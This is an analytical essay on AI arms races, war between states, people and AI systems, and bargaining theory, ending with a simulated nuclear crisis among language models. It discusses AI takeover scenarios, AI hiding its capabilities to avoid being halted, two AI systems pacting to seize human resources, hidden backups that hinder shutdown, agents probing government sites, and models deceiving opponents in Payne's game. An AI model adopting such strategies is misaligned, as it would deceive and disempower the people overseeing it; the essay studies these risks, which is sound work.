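More teams usually make a disaster more likely. When five teams know nothing about their capabilities, each expects to win only one time in five. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning as much as it would in a two-team race, but adds less to the chance of disaster, because the team's AI will probably not be the one that gets built. More teams can make a disaster less likely when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. At *μ* = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

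Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always the safest of the three information conditions in their model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners too. Teams that know nothing have neither reason. Developers in late 2026 do have information about their rivals. Public tests rank new models within days of their release, and the leading ones were almost level in November. But test scores measure finished products and may reveal little about who is closest to superintelligence.

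The model assumes that precautions always slow development. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files, so some safety work probably helps a company win. At full enmity, teams in the model consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory, even if the disaster is human extinction. A team that considered the disaster worse would take more precautions. The model includes only one finished AI, so it supports the claim that races produce misaligned systems but has no bearing on whether rival systems would fight.

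### When a race could become a war

Rendall and colleagues think a race between states could also lead to war, because automated forces leave leaders less time to think. Some governments might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several have promised not to, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch decision, and a weak state that was losing ground might find such a system attractive. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence, each conclude that it was stronger, and go to war expecting to win.

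Rendall and colleagues also consider a preventive war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. States have started wars before because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A superintelligent system might find a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps, leaving that country unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to avoid being at a rival's mercy. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves faster and faster. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

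Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that preventive war is most plausible when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate its rival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task.

Rendall and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders who think of it as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project. Bombing its data centres might, but the leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over its use of computers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence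 would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to end any technical lead before it matters.

Presidents now talk about superintelligence in public, so disbelief in it is becoming a weaker reason to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack on a rival. The risk of nuclear retaliation is as strong a reason as ever. A government would have to be convinced that its rival was about to gain decisive power and that an attack would prevent it, and at present both would be very hard to establish. War by miscalculation seems more likely than a planned attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis even when the fear is unfounded.

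### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that fear of attack could restrain the race. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state would not try to gain control over others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and hacking and, if those failed, attack the data centres.

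The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, but a state would lose an AI project rather than its cities, which makes the threat easier to believe. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that without such a restraint, officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Deterrence by sabotage requires each state to know roughly how close its rivals are. Satellites cannot photograph algorithms, and a government that misread the signs could bomb a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. If they were not, a state would have to threaten to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, a preventive attack that seems very hard to imagine.

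The threat of sabotage could also make an AI takeover easier. A developer that expected sabotage would protect its data centres, keep hidden backups of its models and perhaps put an AI in charge of defending them. These measures would make a misaligned system harder to switch off. But governments that had practised disabling each other's AI projects would have some idea of how to disable an AI that had escaped its owner's control.

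### The case for racing

People who want their country to race to AGI often accept that AI is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it from four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and at least one rival is racing or probably will. If all four are true, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

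Racing could also bring benefits sooner, since AGI might cure diseases and make people much richer. Safety researchers may learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, and could use the powerful ones as assistants. If so, slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

In his 2024 essay series on superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support, because in its model a team with a large enough lead takes every precaution. But a country would have to cut corners on safety while trying to build that lead, and the lead might frighten its rival into attacking.

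Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not start a preventive war before the United States succeeded. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and they reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in the United States.

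It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has itself behaved inconsistently, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But in 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than 53 billion dollars. This is a company's plan rather than a government programme, but so are OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Even if China is not racing now, it might start if it became convinced that the United States was.

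Advocates of racing are right that one careful country cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, and perhaps to avoid falling far behind in the meantime, but a much weaker reason to speed up, especially if the other side is waiting to see what the first country does.

### When self-interest favours a pause

The prisoner's dilemma disappears if racing is sufficiently dangerous for the country that wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

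- A misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival's AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions leads to the collapse of society.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can no longer take it back.

These five rest on different assumptions, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has to consider the other four. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's.

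In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this with two states that can each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its AI escapes control, in which case both states lose *C*. *C* can be as large as the states believe it to be, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team with full enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory.

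Suppose the two states are equally capable, losing the race safely is worth nothing, and *C* is 3, so that losing control would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, racing against a state that has paused gives about an 82 per cent chance of winning. The expected payoffs are then roughly:

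| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.50 | A gets −0.19, B gets 0.33 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.33, B gets −0.19 | A gets −0.03, B gets −0.03 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, because a better chance of winning does not make up for the added risk of catastrophe, but if B races, A does better by racing. Both prefer a mutual pause, and neither has a reason to break it as long as it trusts the other to keep it. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

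The result depends heavily on *C*. With the other numbers unchanged, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and both pause whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9. If the states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader should then pause even if its rival races, but the rival should race, because cutting corners while the leader is careful is its best chance of catching up. A state that paused on its own could therefore be overtaken by a less careful one.

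Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite public letters from AI researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up after a 2023 summit in Britain. Most of this evidence predates the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, so it only weakly supports a prediction about the US government. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. It treats each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may value a victory this year more than safety ten years from now. Still, its main point is hard to dispute. Whether racing is rational depends on how bad a government thinks losing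 control would be, and nobody can assume that governments would consider the harm minor.

Warnings about the power of AI could lead governments to take superintelligence more seriously, which could make either a pause or a war more likely. A government that expects AI to escape everyone's control has a reason to stop and to want its rival to stop. If it instead expects AI to obey its rival perfectly, it has a reason to attack before the rival finishes building it.

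Rivals can also cooperate without a pause. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would similarly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It would do less to prevent a war between AI systems, and armies might even rely on AI more once they trusted it to follow orders.

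### Promises and pressure in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predicted, which is that the size of a developer's lead determines how careful it can be. Anthropic has presented itself as one of the most cautious developers, so the change is good evidence that competition affects even companies that worry about safety.

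Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump's position, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

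One would expect these replies if many developers would like to slow down but do not trust each other to do it. A company can safely accept evaluators on its own because they barely affect its position in the race, but it would lose a lot of ground by slowing down unless its competitors did the same.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). So a leading company can pause despite competition. But in November, OpenAI joined its main competitors in releasing new flagship models.

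On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies would adopt internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee for AI. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These measures might help a company notice that a system is misaligned, but they do not remove the pressure to release it before a competitor does.

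Four days earlier, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about superintelligence and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The announcement included no limit on development. The channel could still be valuable, because accidents and misunderstandings are among the more likely ways a race could become a war.

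Military competition also put pressure on AI companies. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and that the government briefly banned the company. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to provide AI technology. Anthropic's refusal did little to keep AI out of the armed forces because several other companies were willing to supply it.

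### The false report about a Chinese ship

A close call in the spring of 2026 showed how hurried military adoption of AI can create danger. During the American war with Iran, a false, AI-assisted intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in September (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

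The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command, who had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war".

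CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Three Democratic senators later called for the inspectors general of the military and intelligence agencies to investigate this case and a reported AI targeting error in Iran, but the material they released did not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Boarding the ship also might not have led to a war, because China might only have protested.

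If CNN's account is accurate, competition contributed to the mistake. Ynetnews reports that the US military is adopting AI quickly, in part because it fears falling behind China. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a plan to give AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. Some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid AI adoption pressures analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in American intelligence.

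The chatbot made a mistake, and people nearly acted on it. The case therefore supports the claim that an AI race can bring countries closer to war. It is not evidence that AI systems would start wars or turn on people, because no AI system here fought anyone or acted on goals of its own. The case also shows the value of delay. The officials had time to check the report because people still had to board the ship, whereas an automated system could have acted on the same false information before anyone checked it.

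## When rational rivals fight and when they make a deal

A false report like the one about the Chinese ship could start a war that neither side wanted. It is harder to explain why two rivals that understand their situation would fight, because war destroys things they could have divided. The side that wins a province would rather have got it without losing an army. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that many familiar explanations of war show why a side might gain from fighting, but not why it couldn't gain as much by negotiating. His own explanation was about states, and other researchers have since applied it to AI systems.

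### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, such as a region's electricity supply. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war does damage of *a* to A and *b* to B. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*, so both prefer any division between those two points to war.

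If *p* is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both sides would accept any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. They might settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which leaves each of them 0.1 better off than fighting. If A were stronger, it would get a larger share, but both sides would still have a reason to make a deal.

This result assumes that both sides recognise there is a true probability of victory, that they can divide the prize, and that they like a guaranteed half of it at least as much as a 50 per cent chance of all of it. Fearon considers the last assumption safe for most governments, since a leader who enjoyed such gambles would eventually lose the country. It is less safe for an AI. A system whose goal required at least 80 per cent of the electricity would gain nothing from 70 per cent, so it might as well fight for all of it.

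### Why rivals can miss a deal

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance at 0.8, B puts A's chance at 0.5, and war would leave each side 0.1 worse off. A wants at least 0.7 and B offers at most 0.6. They fight because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than their combined loss of 0.2 from war. If war left each side 0.2 worse off, A would settle for 0.6 and B would offer up to 0.7, so they could make a deal despite the disagreement.

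They could avoid the war by sharing their private information, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can believe the other's claims. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, and made no real concessions. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but Russia would have dismissed any claim of strength, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. States can make a warning more believable by backing it with an expensive step, such as mobilising troops, but Fearon points out that this can itself increase the danger of war.

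Rivals can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A does not know whether war would do B damage worth 0.1 or 0.3 of the prize. B would accept a demand for 0.7 of the prize in either case. It would accept a demand for 0.9 only if the damage would be 0.3. Otherwise it would fight, leaving A with 0.5 on average after the damage to A. The larger demand is worth more to A if the greater damage to B is more likely than not. A would then knowingly risk a war to get a better deal.

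Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize worth 1, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both prizes. A's chance of winning is 0.8 now but will fall to 0.1 in the second period, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can let it have the whole first prize, but in the second period B would fight rather than give A more than 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

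B would like to prevent this, because the war leaves it with only 0.3 on average. If B could credibly promise A all of the first prize and 0.6 of the second, A would get 1.6 and B 0.4, and both would be better off than after a war. But once B is stronger, it can get at least 0.8 of the second prize's value by breaking the promise, so A has no reason to believe B.

A's attack is a preventive war, even if A doesn't expect B ever to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining power fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A rising power can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up part of what is making it stronger. Even a large expected shift in power does not always lead to an attack, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would fight a preventive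 war over superintelligence.

An advantage to whoever attacks first causes a similar problem. Suppose A would win 75 per cent of the wars it started but only 45 per cent of those B started, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.55, so no division would keep both from attacking. Fearon thinks that such large advantages are rare between states and that smaller ones mostly make other problems worse. First-strike advantages might be larger in the kind of standoff between people and AI that Totschnig fears.

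Finally, the rivals may be unable to divide the prize. In the first example, if one side has to take everything, the other would rather fight than get nothing. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better than war for both. Fearon says Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But the loser could start a war after the draw, so a lottery works only if both sides can commit to accepting the result. Fearon thinks indivisible prizes are rarely the real cause of war, because rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on another issue.

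### People and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks these obstacles are unusually serious between people and AI. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out far more powerful systems because they would lose too little by fighting to care about a bargain, and he compares them to people stepping on ant-hills. The systems he considers would not need a government of their own to start a war. They could rise up inside existing countries, as in a civil war, perhaps beginning with a state with weak institutions.

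#### Capabilities nobody can measure

Generals can count a rival's tanks and study its previous wars, but there has never been a war between people and AI. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of military victory. Researchers cannot read a modern AI system's plans directly, and a system may behave differently in a new situation than it did in testing. Biological weapons that kill people might not harm a machine, but the machine might have weaknesses that nobody has thought to look for.

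These difficulties alone do not make a deal fail, since two sides with no idea who would win might agree that the odds were even. Goldstein therefore adds reasons to expect the sides to disagree about the odds. AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently from people, both sides have reasons to bluff, and many people may assume that AI will always be docile and that humans are certain to win. The last reason is plausible, but it describes a human mistake that Fearon's theory of rational rivals does not predict.

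An AI might also hide its strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it. If such systems are not too common and are unlikely to get caught, all of them do better by appearing weaker, whether or not they mean people any harm. People would then misjudge an AI's strength and might offer it much less than it thought it could win.

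#### Power that keeps shifting

In the two-period example, A could be people and B an AI that is improving quickly. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to gain power relative to people. More data and computing power tend to make AI systems more capable, new abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems may help build better AI systems. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous, because rivals may be able to adjust a bargain as power shifts if the shift is slow.

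The bargain can also shift the balance of power. An AI becomes weaker if it agrees to an off switch and stronger if people agree to let it improve itself. Limiting how much it may improve does not avoid the problem, because it still gains some of the power that people were worried about.

For now, people can stop a rising AI by switching it off or halting its development, and they would lose much less by doing so than by fighting a war. Declining states seldom have such an option against their rivals. In Mohseni's model, people halt AI development when they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one. Halting can leave both sides worse off, because a believable promise of good treatment might have let both benefit from further progress. Mohseni thinks such a promise is most likely to work if people secure it while they can still halt development. But the means of enforcing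 it would have to keep working against an AI that might later outthink the enforcers.

#### Nothing familiar to spare

Goldstein's third problem affects how destructive a war would become more than whether it would start. Enemies sometimes limit a war without signing anything, by stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. Goldstein uses this table to show why they matter:

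| | AI limits the war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **People limit the war** | People get 0.4, AI gets 0.4 | People get 0, AI gets 0.3 |
| **People fight a total war** | People get 0.3, AI gets 0 | People get 0.1, AI gets 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both limit the war, but if only one does, the result is disastrous for that side. With these payoffs, people should limit the war only if they think the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

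Shared customs could make each side more confident about how the other will behave. But an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people could not attack them without endangering the residents nearby. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. Goldstein fears that if the two sides differ in these ways, a war would escalate until each was trying to disable the other completely.

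He suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow and property rights that would make trade with people worth preserving. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect, and publishing a list that matches each human city to a group of AI computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking. Some of these remedies could make other problems worse. For example, a territory full of data centres would make limits on a war easier to recognise, but it would also help AI systems become stronger.

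### Two AI systems

AI systems might be able to solve bargaining problems that people cannot. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how researchers could make wars between AI systems less likely. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton starts from Fearon's causes of war and considers which would remain if both sides were very capable machines.

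#### Inspection and treaties

Private information would be less of a problem if rival systems could inspect each other. A system that could prove it was strong would have reason to do so, because weaker rivals would then give in. The next strongest would have to prove its strength too, or rivals would underestimate it. In some circumstances this continues until every system has revealed how strong it is.

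A system might still refuse an inspection that would expose a weakness. Clifton suggests that two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies examine each other, and receive back only the information they need for a deal. In the earlier example, where A thought its chance of winning was 0.8 and B thought A's chance was 0.5, the copies might report that it was 0.7. With costs of 0.1 each, both sides would then prefer any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 to war, and neither would have learned how the other planned to fight.

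The two systems would still have to trust this procedure. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that a party cannot credibly promise not to exploit information after seeing it. Inspection can therefore solve the information problem only if the systems have already solved part of the commitment problem, for example by making sure the copies cannot report anything else.

The systems could make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal was to carry it out. In the two-period example, B could hand control of the second prize to a successor that would give A 0.6 of it. A would then have no reason to attack, even though B was about to become much stronger. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might instead rewrite its own goals to become better at making promises. The change would persuade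 others only if they could see at least some of those goals.

States have cruder versions of these methods. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use an AI advantage to crush them. The United States could send signals that would be hard to fake, or make it difficult or impossible for itself to crush them. A successor bound to a treaty would be an extreme case of the second method, because no later government could repeal the treaty.

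#### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might not use these solutions. First, a system that stopped to design a more transparent successor might fall dangerously far behind its rival. Second, AI systems may learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other or build reliable successors, and they would then be little better than people at avoiding war. Third, some systems may be too complicated to inspect, and the only way to find out how hard such a system would fight might be to run simulations that take a great deal of computing power.

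The first two reasons apply mainly to the period when several powerful AI systems first appear. The second already has some support, because agents have broken into other organisations' computers, while nobody has shown that rival systems can verify each other's promises.

Being better at making binding commitments can also cause a war. Suppose two systems are dividing a prize worth 1. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning it all in a war, and fighting would reduce each system's payoff by 0.1, so each would normally accept any share above 0.4. But before they talk, each binds itself to reject anything below 0.55, hoping that the other will have to give way. The two demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the prize, so the systems fight and get 0.4 each on average. If they had been less able to bind themselves, one of them could have backed down.

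The systems could agree in advance on another way to settle the dispute if their demands clash. Clifton also mentions that designers could make threats less harmful by having an AI respond to a threat to do something trivial, such as simulating clouds, as though it were a threat to something its owners cared about. A rival could then get what it wanted by threatening the trivial act, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. These ideas remain largely theoretical, and Clifton warns that a small improvement in AI systems' ability to commit could increase the harm from conflict by encouraging them to make more threats.

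Some systems might also want to hurt each other. Training could encourage this if it rewarded a system for beating its opponents instead of for its own results. In the first example, war was worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so A would accept any share above 0.5. Suppose A dislikes each gain to B half as much as it likes an equal gain to itself. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to A, while an equal split is worth only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A would hold out for a share of about 0.57, which leaves fewer deals that both sides could accept. Clifton considers it unlikely that a system would be so spiteful that it would lose nothing by going to war, but milder spite would make every other obstacle worse.

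### Which pair has the worse obstacles

Goldstein compares wars between people and AI with ordinary human wars, and Clifton discusses how AI systems could avoid fighting each other. Neither of them ranks the two pairs, but their arguments can be put side by side:

| Obstacle | People and AI systems | Two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Judging who would win | No previous wars, and people cannot read an AI's plans | No previous wars, but the systems might learn to inspect each other |
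| Shifting power | AI systems will probably gain on people | Either system could suddenly pull ahead |
| Keeping promises | Governments change, and an AI might outgrow whatever enforces its promises | A jointly built successor might enforce a treaty |
| Limiting a war | Few similarities to build on | Both have computers and copies that the other could spare |
| Clashing commitments | Possible | Possible, and worse if the systems can bind themselves firmly |

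Overall, people and AI systems appear to face worse obstacles to a deal than two AI systems do, mainly because power will probably shift one way, from people to machines, and people have no reliable way to check what a machine will do after the shift. Two AI systems could also overtake each other, but they might eventually be able to reassure each other in ways that people can't.

The word "eventually" makes the conclusion uncertain. Until AI systems can inspect each other and build successors that keep treaties, most of Goldstein's reasons also apply to conflicts between them. Their abilities are just as hard to measure, and may change even faster relative to each other than relative to people. In the early years of a multipolar world, AI systems might be about as likely to fail to reach a deal with each other as with humans.

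The amount each side would lose in a war could also change the comparison. If AI systems still depended on human engineers and power stations, a war with people would be very damaging to both sides, so both would prefer a wider range of deals to fighting. Two AI systems with well-hidden backups might have much less to lose by fighting each other. If each would lose only 0.01 of the value at stake, a disagreement of more than 2 percentage points about the odds of winning would be enough to prevent a deal.

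Even for states, the theory explains how wars can happen better than it predicts which disputes will lead to war. Fearon acknowledges that private information and the lack of a world government are always present, although most disputes end peacefully. He also accepts that irrational leaders and domestic politics cause wars. Applying the theory to machines requires guesses about what goals they will have and how well they will understand each other. The theory therefore gives a modest reason to expect more trouble between people and AI than between AI systems, but not a probability for either kind of war.

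### Peace at people's expense

In this theory, a surrender counts as a peaceful deal. Suppose people have a 5 per cent chance of winning a war against a much stronger AI. If winning is worth 1 to them and their losses from fighting would be 0.1, war is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so they would do better to surrender and get nothing than to fight. The AI could then take control of the world without a war, which is one reason a low chance of war with AI would not mean a low chance of an AI takeover.

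People could also end up worse off without surrendering everything. Mohseni notes that a bargain guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, which may be less than people had before AI existed. In the model, people have leverage because the AI needs something from them and they can damage it. Suppose the AI would lose 20 per cent of its output without human help, and people could destroy another 5 per cent in a conflict. If the AI did not care about people, it would leave them at most 25 per cent of all resources. If they needed 30 per cent to live as well as before, they would be worse off even under a peaceful deal.

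This prediction depends on the AI wanting what people have. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

Two AI systems can make a deal that leaves people out. In a hypothetical world with 100 units of resources, people hold 50 and two AI systems hold 25 each. A war between the systems would destroy 15 units belonging to people and 10 belonging to the systems. The systems could instead agree to take everything people have and split it equally.

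| | People have | Each AI system has on average |
|---|---|---|
| No war and no pact | 50 | 25 |
| War between the AI systems | 35 | 20 |
| Pact against people | 0 | 50 |

The pact is the best outcome for both AI systems and the worst for people. People would lose 15 units in a war and 50 under the pact, so their expected loss from war would be higher only if war were more than three times as likely as the pact. War would be just as bad for them as the pact if the winner went on to take their remaining 35 units.

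Inspection and binding treaties could prevent the war, but they could also make the pact possible. A successor built by the two systems to keep the peace between them could just as easily enforce their division of people's resources. The pact is attractive in this example because the systems lose nothing by taking those resources, and each gains 25 units. If people could make each system lose more than that in the attempt, both would do better to leave people alone.

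## How AI systems have treated each other so far

Bargaining theory shows what two AI systems could gain from a war, or from a pact against people, but not which they would choose. Researchers have started to look for evidence by having language models play against each other in games ranging from a simulated nuclear crisis to a contest over a few tokens. The models' choices had no consequences outside these games. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, happened on real computers, and nobody had asked the agents involved to work together.

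### A nuclear crisis between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more nuclear warheads, while the other had a larger army and a risk-taking leader. The crises they faced included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a government's fight for survival.

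In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. Actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and notified only that model.

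Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, went off in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents escalated its less extreme choices. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

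Threats seldom made opponents back down. Opponents backed down 25 per cent of the time after an action at the nuclear level, and 18 per cent of the time after an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

The models also misled each other. Claude usually did what it said it would do when the stakes were low, but when they were higher, most of its actions went further than it had said they would. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign in the 19th. Gemini had just predicted, based on GPT-5.2's record of restraint, that it would stick to conventional forces. By using their reputations to deceive, the models worsened the problem of private information that Fearon describes.

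A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else did. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. On Payne's scale, where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. A safety test without a deadline would therefore have made the model look peaceful. A player that will certainly lose when time runs out resembles a state that expects to grow weaker, because waiting is the worst option for both.

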